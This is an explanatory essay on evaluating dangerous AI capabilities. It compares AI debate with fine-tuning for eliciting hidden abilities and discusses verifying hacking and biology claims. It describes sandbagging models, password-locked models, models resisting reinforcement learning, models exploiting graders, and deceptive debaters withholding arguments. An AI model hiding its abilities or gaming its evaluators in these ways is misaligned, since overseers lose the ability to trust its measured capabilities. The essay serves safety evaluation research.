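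A developer that wants to release its model should not choose what to redact from a debate, because it could remove evidence that the model is dangerous. A third party could instead replace each redacted passage with a short description and tell the judge whether the passage matters to the verdict. The description might still be slanted. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so both debaters should see the original and be able to challenge the description.

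### Why hacking is easier to check than biology

Software can score many hacking tests, so nobody has to read the attack to know that it worked. In the exercises that Goemans and colleagues recommend, the model succeeds if it finds a hidden piece of text. They say that developers can usually convert even complex, multi-step exercises into this format.

Some claims about hacking still need experts to check them. *Antiproof* (2026) tests whole attacks in a realistic environment because automatic detectors work for only some types of software flaw, and a flaw they find may be useless to an attacker. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check a complete attack on encryption by running the code, but a claim to have made an attack somewhat faster may need a formal proof, and experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

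Testing a claim about biological abilities usually requires people at every stage. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

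With ten people per group, such a trial has the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The grades also measure how good a plan looks on paper, and confirming that it would work could require laboratory work that nobody should do. A judge who sees only the grades can't tell whether the graders missed a mistake that would make the plan fail, and the honest debater can't point to one without discussing the plan.

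Details of a software flaw also tend to become safe to reveal once someone fixes it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) withheld most of the flaws the model had found and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. For some of the withheld flaws, they published a hash, which is a short code computed from a document that changes if the document is altered. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

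A hash shows that a document existed, but not that its contents are true. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews. According to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November 2026 and confirmed 94.2% of them. That removes much of the doubt that the flaws were real. But Anthropic hired the firms and prioritised the most serious findings, so the rate may differ for the rest of the 37,966 candidates.

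A debater could use a hash to commit to a secret witness before the verdict, so that the developer could check later whether the judge was right. This would work less well for biology, where a method for making a pathogen may never be safe to publish because nobody can patch the human body as they would a program.

### A proof that the debater may not show

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government but would not publish their methods. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies named no affected algorithm. It adds that one government notice found no immediate and widespread threat, while another called the discoveries a significant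 threat. Both notices could be right, but outsiders cannot tell how serious the weaknesses are.

A judge would be in the same position if a debater claimed to have a proof that it could not show. The claim is evidence only to the extent that honest debaters make it more often than dishonest ones. Suppose the judge starts with a 30% probability that the model has the ability, and debaters arguing that it does always claim a secret proof when they are right. If they also always claim one when they are wrong, the probability stays at 30%. If they claim one only half the time when they are wrong, it rises to 46%.

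An independent check provides much stronger evidence. If a cleared expert confirms 90% of real proofs and wrongly confirms 5% of bluffs, a confirmation raises the probability that the proof is real from 46% to 94%. Actions that take substantial resources can also make a secret claim more credible. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They would have less reason to do this if they had found nothing.

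If a debater says its proof is too dangerous to put in the transcript, the judge should ask it to submit the proof to a contained test or a cleared expert, and ignore the claim if the debater refuses. If no check is possible, the judge should give the secret proof little weight, but should also give less weight to the absence of a public proof.

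## Debate compared with fine-tuning a model to reveal its abilities

Instead of arguing about whether a model can do something, assessors can sometimes train it to do its best and measure how well it does. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning on correct demonstrations the most widely used way to bring out an ability that a model is hiding. Researchers have also tested whether fine-tuning works on models whose hidden abilities they already knew, but nobody appears to have tested debate this way.

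### Training a model to do its best

Fine-tuning-based elicitation usually has five steps:

1. The assessors choose a task and divide its problems into a training set and a test set.
2. They measure how well the model does on the test set with the best prompt they can find.
3. They train it on the training set. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations, which are examples of good solutions. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely.
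4. They measure its performance on the test set again.
5. They compare the two results to see how much prompting alone had missed.

In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its language model gpt-oss to reveal its dangerous abilities before publishing the model's parameters. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the original model scored zero on a set of open-ended questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the human expert baseline.

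Training may also work on a model that fails deliberately, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests why a few examples could be enough. To sandbag, a model has to recognise that it is being tested and decide to do badly. Training will probably remove this step if the model imitates good solutions better without it, and "do not sandbag" is a simple rule to learn. Mahran's proof about strong models that imitate weak ones does not rule this out, because training changes the model.

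### Tests on models with a known hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models that do a task well only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise perform like a much weaker model. They could measure how well a model did with the password, and then how much of that performance training recovered without it.

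On programming and mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a full solution. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model that was often wrong, accuracy usually stayed well below what the password produced, however many were used.

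This is a problem when assessors test a model stronger than themselves, because their best demonstrations may come from people or older models. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. They say their result weakens the conclusions from such a test.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods for eliciting models' hidden abilities. According to the summary by Le, Tan and Williams-King in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, but adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity could not. Only fine-tuning worked for code-writing abilities.

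Le and colleagues then found a better way to adjust the internal activity, by setting one component of it to the value it takes when the model is performing honestly. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. It needed only two to five pairs of examples, but each pair included one of the model performing honestly, which the researchers could get by using the password. Assessors who have never seen a model at its best may have no such examples. They might get them from a harmless subject, since examples from school science questions also brought out hazardous knowledge. But the adjustment did not carry over between models that had come to hide their abilities in different ways, and it failed entirely on one kind of model.

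Taylor and colleagues made the test more realistic by not telling the assessors which models were sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team tried to identify those two. With up to 160 person-hours for prompting, reading transcripts and examining internal activity, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

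The poor result was partly due to lack of time. Oak, one of the sandbagging models, hid its ability only on a set of hacking challenges, and the team did not manage to set up training for tasks that involve tools. The researchers later found that training on a single demonstration would have brought out Oak's ability. Training Oak on other tasks did not help. The other model, Cedar, held back on many kinds of task, and training it on one science question raised its hacking score by 17 percentage points.

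Fine-tuning may reveal an ability more easily in models trained to hide it than in models that hide it for their own reasons. In a small artificial experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, eliciting the ability took two to four times as much data from models that had hidden it from the start of their training as from models that learned to hide it later. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that some models built to resist reinforcement learning succeeded, although training on demonstrations quickly recovered their abilities.

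### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A model that succeeds after training may have learned the skill from that training. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, the password raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 13 percentage points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. The training may have taught Oak something new, or it may have brought out an ability that the password did not. Training also raised the score of a model that was not hiding anything by 10 points on a set of science questions, so the team could not treat a large gain as proof of sandbagging.

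A single training example can give away the answer, as it did in tic-tac-toe. After training on one winning game, most of the models won nearly every time. The opponent was a program that always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making behaviour that a model could already produce more reliable, and creation as expanding the range of behaviour it can produce. It argues that a gain after training does not show which one happened, whether the training used demonstrations or reinforcement. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for distinguishing teaching from elicitation. As a rougher check, assessors could give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If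 that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill.

The assessors do not need to make this distinction for the claim about the 30-step network attack. If the model succeeds within the claim's limits on fine-tuning, the claim is true even if the model learned something from the fine-tuning. If the original training cost $1 billion in computing, the 0.1% limit would be $1 million, the low end of the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for a serious attacker.

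The difference between teaching a model an ability and revealing one it already has matters more if the developer keeps the parameters secure and does not let customers fine-tune the model. Success that depends on teaching the model something new would then be little evidence of what customers could do, but if the training only revealed the ability, a customer might bring it out with a clever prompt.

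### What a failure after training leaves open

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes produces. In one of Greenblatt and colleagues' methods, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total, and trained on the best of them. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would produce about 32 successes to learn from, while one that succeeds once in a million would probably produce none. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden programming ability but worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model's visible performance was very poor.

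Fine-tuning is harder to use when an attack has 30 steps. If a model has a 50% chance of getting through each step, it will complete all 30 about once in a billion attempts. At 100 million tokens per attempt, even 32,000 attempts would take 3.2 trillion tokens. Assessors can reward partial progress instead, but they then have to be able to recognize it.

Fine-tuning also requires people who can demonstrate good performance or recognise it. Redwood Research notes that a grader can spend a week evaluating something a model produced in five minutes, so they may still be able to judge the work of a somewhat stronger model. If the model is much stronger, training may teach it to exploit the grader's mistakes. Human demonstrations can also be unsuitable, because AI agents often work differently from people and might do worse if they learned to work like them. On one set of research tasks, for example,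 agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.

OpenAI's attempt to bring out hacking ability in gpt-oss shows that a negative result can be hard to interpret. Wallace and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose slightly, possibly by chance. Without hints, it never succeeded on any of five simulated networks, before or after training. Imitating a stronger model's solutions did not help either, even when gpt-oss first put them into its own words.

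The researchers saw few failures specific to hacking. More often, the model mismanaged its time, used tools badly or gave up too soon on promising approaches. Kang and colleagues later raised other models' hacking scores by making them continue after they had stopped. This gives an opponent a specific reason to question the result, though it does not show that gpt-oss could have attacked the networks. Wallace and colleagues also list weaknesses in their study, including basic tools and a small training set with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

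### How the two methods compare

| | Debate | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes as input | Existing evidence, two capable debaters and a judge | Access to train the model, a set of tasks, and demonstrations or a way to grade attempts |
| What it produces | Arguments about the evidence, and a verdict | A trained model and records of its attempts |
| Can it prove an ability claim? | Only if a debater finds a witness | Yes, if the trained model succeeds within the limits of the claim |
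| Can it prove an inability claim? | No, but it can test whether the search was thorough | No, but it can rule out more ways of using the model |
| What a negative result is worth | More if the opponent could have found a flaw in the search and would have reported it | More if this training would have brought out the ability |
| What the assessors must know | Enough to recognise a flaw once a debater points it out | How to demonstrate or grade good performance |
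| Cost | Low if the debaters only write, higher if they run tests | Training data, computing power and many long attempts |
| Effect of a deceptive model | As a debater, it may withhold its best argument | It may hide the ability on tasks outside the training set, or resist the training |

Fine-tuning is better than debate when assessors can run the task and score the result automatically. A success shows that the model can do the task, and training can bring out a hidden ability without the model's cooperation.

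Debate could help more than fine-tuning when the tests have failed and nobody knows why. Assessors cannot learn from another failed attempt whether the training set was too narrow or the software stopped the runs too early, but a debater might work this out from the records. Outside experts could also use debate when the developer will not let them train the model, as long as they can see the test records.

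Both methods require assessors with some skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a suggestion by Irving and Askell that debate becomes useful only once judges reach a minimum level of ability. With fine-tuning, assessors may not need to follow each step of an attack if they can grade its result automatically, but someone still has to design the test.

Debate usually takes fewer resources than fine-tuning, particularly in the short version that Elasky and colleagues suggest, which consists of only an answer, a critique and a verdict. A developer could ask for a critique before running another round of training.

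### Training as evidence in a safety case

In their template for arguing that a model cannot enable serious cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues use fine-tuning to support the claims that the assessors tried hard enough to elicit the model's best performance and that the model was not sandbagging. They want the developer to write a report on the elicitation and give it to independent reviewers, along with the transcripts of individual runs.

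They also describe how each claim could fail. A government might train the model on a private database of software flaws and get better results than the assessors did. Other users might have found improvements that they have not published. The demonstrations might not suit the model, or it might fail to apply what it learned to new problems. They argue that a model could sandbag despite fine-tuning only if its abilities had jumped suddenly, so the developer should also check whether its models are improving steadily.

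An opposing debater could use any of these objections. Goemans and colleagues suggest a partial answer to the objections about better-equipped attackers, which is to set a cautious threshold so that a model has to fail by a wide margin. They also say that assessors should keep improving the prompts, tools and training until the obvious failures disappear and further work brings diminishing returns. But diminishing returns can mislead, as they did in Kang and colleagues' experiment.

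### Letting debaters choose the next experiment

A developer could combine the two methods by having debaters propose elicitation experiments and argue about whether those experiments were adequate. Suppose the assessors run the 30-step attack 29 times with their best prompt, and every attempt fails. They then use reinforcement learning to train the model on several hundred short hacking exercises, and it fails another 29 times. As in the earlier example of mediocre elicitation, the judge concludes that there is a 17.6% probability that the model has the ability. That is too high to clear the model if the threshold is 4.8%.

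The debater arguing "cannot" submits the prompts, training data and logs. Its opponent proposes three more experiments and gives a reason for each:

- Tell the trained model to continue whenever it stops early, because 20 of its last 29 attempts ended when it gave up.
- Train it on demonstrations of long attacks against other test networks, because Oak's hidden ability did not appear after training on different tasks.
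- Allow a billion tokens per attempt, because recent models can make use of larger budgets.

The debater arguing "cannot" replies that the third experiment exceeds the claim's limit of 100 million tokens. The judge agrees, though the developer may want to test a separate claim about the larger budget. The debater also points out that one of the proposed demonstrations uses a network almost identical to the one in the exercise. The judge removes that demonstration because it would give away the solution.

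Before the remaining two experiments begin, everyone agrees on what the results would mean. With 29 attempts per experiment, seven or more successes would show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 10%, and no successes would show that it is below 10% for that method. One to six successes would call for more attempts. The two experiments use up to 5.8 billion tokens, excluding training.

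Suppose the second experiment produces eight successes. The opponent can now cite them as evidence that the model has the ability, and the assessors can run fresh attempts to rule out luck. The other debater can still check whether the remaining demonstrations gave away part of the solution, or whether the model exploited a fault in the test software.

If every attempt fails, the debaters have to argue about how likely the new experiments were to expose an ability that the first round missed. If the chance was 80%, the probability that the model has the ability falls to 4.1%, just low enough to clear the model. If the chance was only 50%, the probability falls to 9.7%, and the developer should keep treating the model as capable.

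The assessors could estimate this chance by running the same experiments on password-locked models that can complete the attack. Exposing the ability in eight out of ten models would give some support to the 80% figure, but ten models would give only a rough estimate. The estimate could also be too high, because it may be easier to elicit an ability from password-locked models than from a model that is deliberately hiding it.

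Researchers have tried parts of this design separately. Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging test had a referee, who judged the assessors' evidence as well as their answers. To win, the assessors had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest one at most 50%, and their evidence had to score at least four out of seven for clarity. But the participants were people, and the rules did not include a debate between the two teams. Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's safety case and raised detailed objections, but they could not order new tests. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which AI debaters chose how to elicit a model's abilities.

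### Rewarding a debater for finding a method that works

The developer could also use the test result, instead of the judge's opinion, to reward the debater arguing that the model can do the task. That debater would name a prompt or training method, the assessors would try it, and the debater would earn points if the model succeeded. The debater would then gain nothing by persuading the judge with a weak argument, although it could still gain by exploiting a fault in the scoring software.

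The debater would need to lose points for each experiment, because otherwise it could propose every method it can think of. If it loses one point per experiment and gains 20 per success, a debater that cares only about points should propose any method it thinks has more than a 5% chance of working. If it proposes nothing, the judge learns that it doesn't think any single method has that good a chance.

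The debater's silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of many unlikely methods could still work. If 20 untried methods each independently have a 4% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 56%, even though none is worth the price of proposing it alone. The developer could lower that price or let the debater test several methods together. A debater that wants to hide the ability would also stay silent, so the developer might offer the reward to several debaters from different sources.

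Redwood Research has proposed something similar for steering reinforcement learning. One model would suggest the strategies that people would think of after a long time, and another would check whether the model in training carried them out as well as expected. If the model in training did suspiciously badly, a person would write a better attempt for it to learn from. Redwood Research says the idea needs more research and reports no tests of it. Rewarding the first model when a strategy worked would make the proposal resemble a debate in which one side searches for a witness.

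All of these designs work best when the assessors can run the real task. To train a model to make a pathogen, they would need dangerous demonstrations or an expert who could grade dangerous plans, and the trained model would be more useful to a criminal than the original. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms, did not release the trained models, and mostly tested them on harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Even if a trained model succeeded on a substitute, the debaters would still have to argue about the real task.
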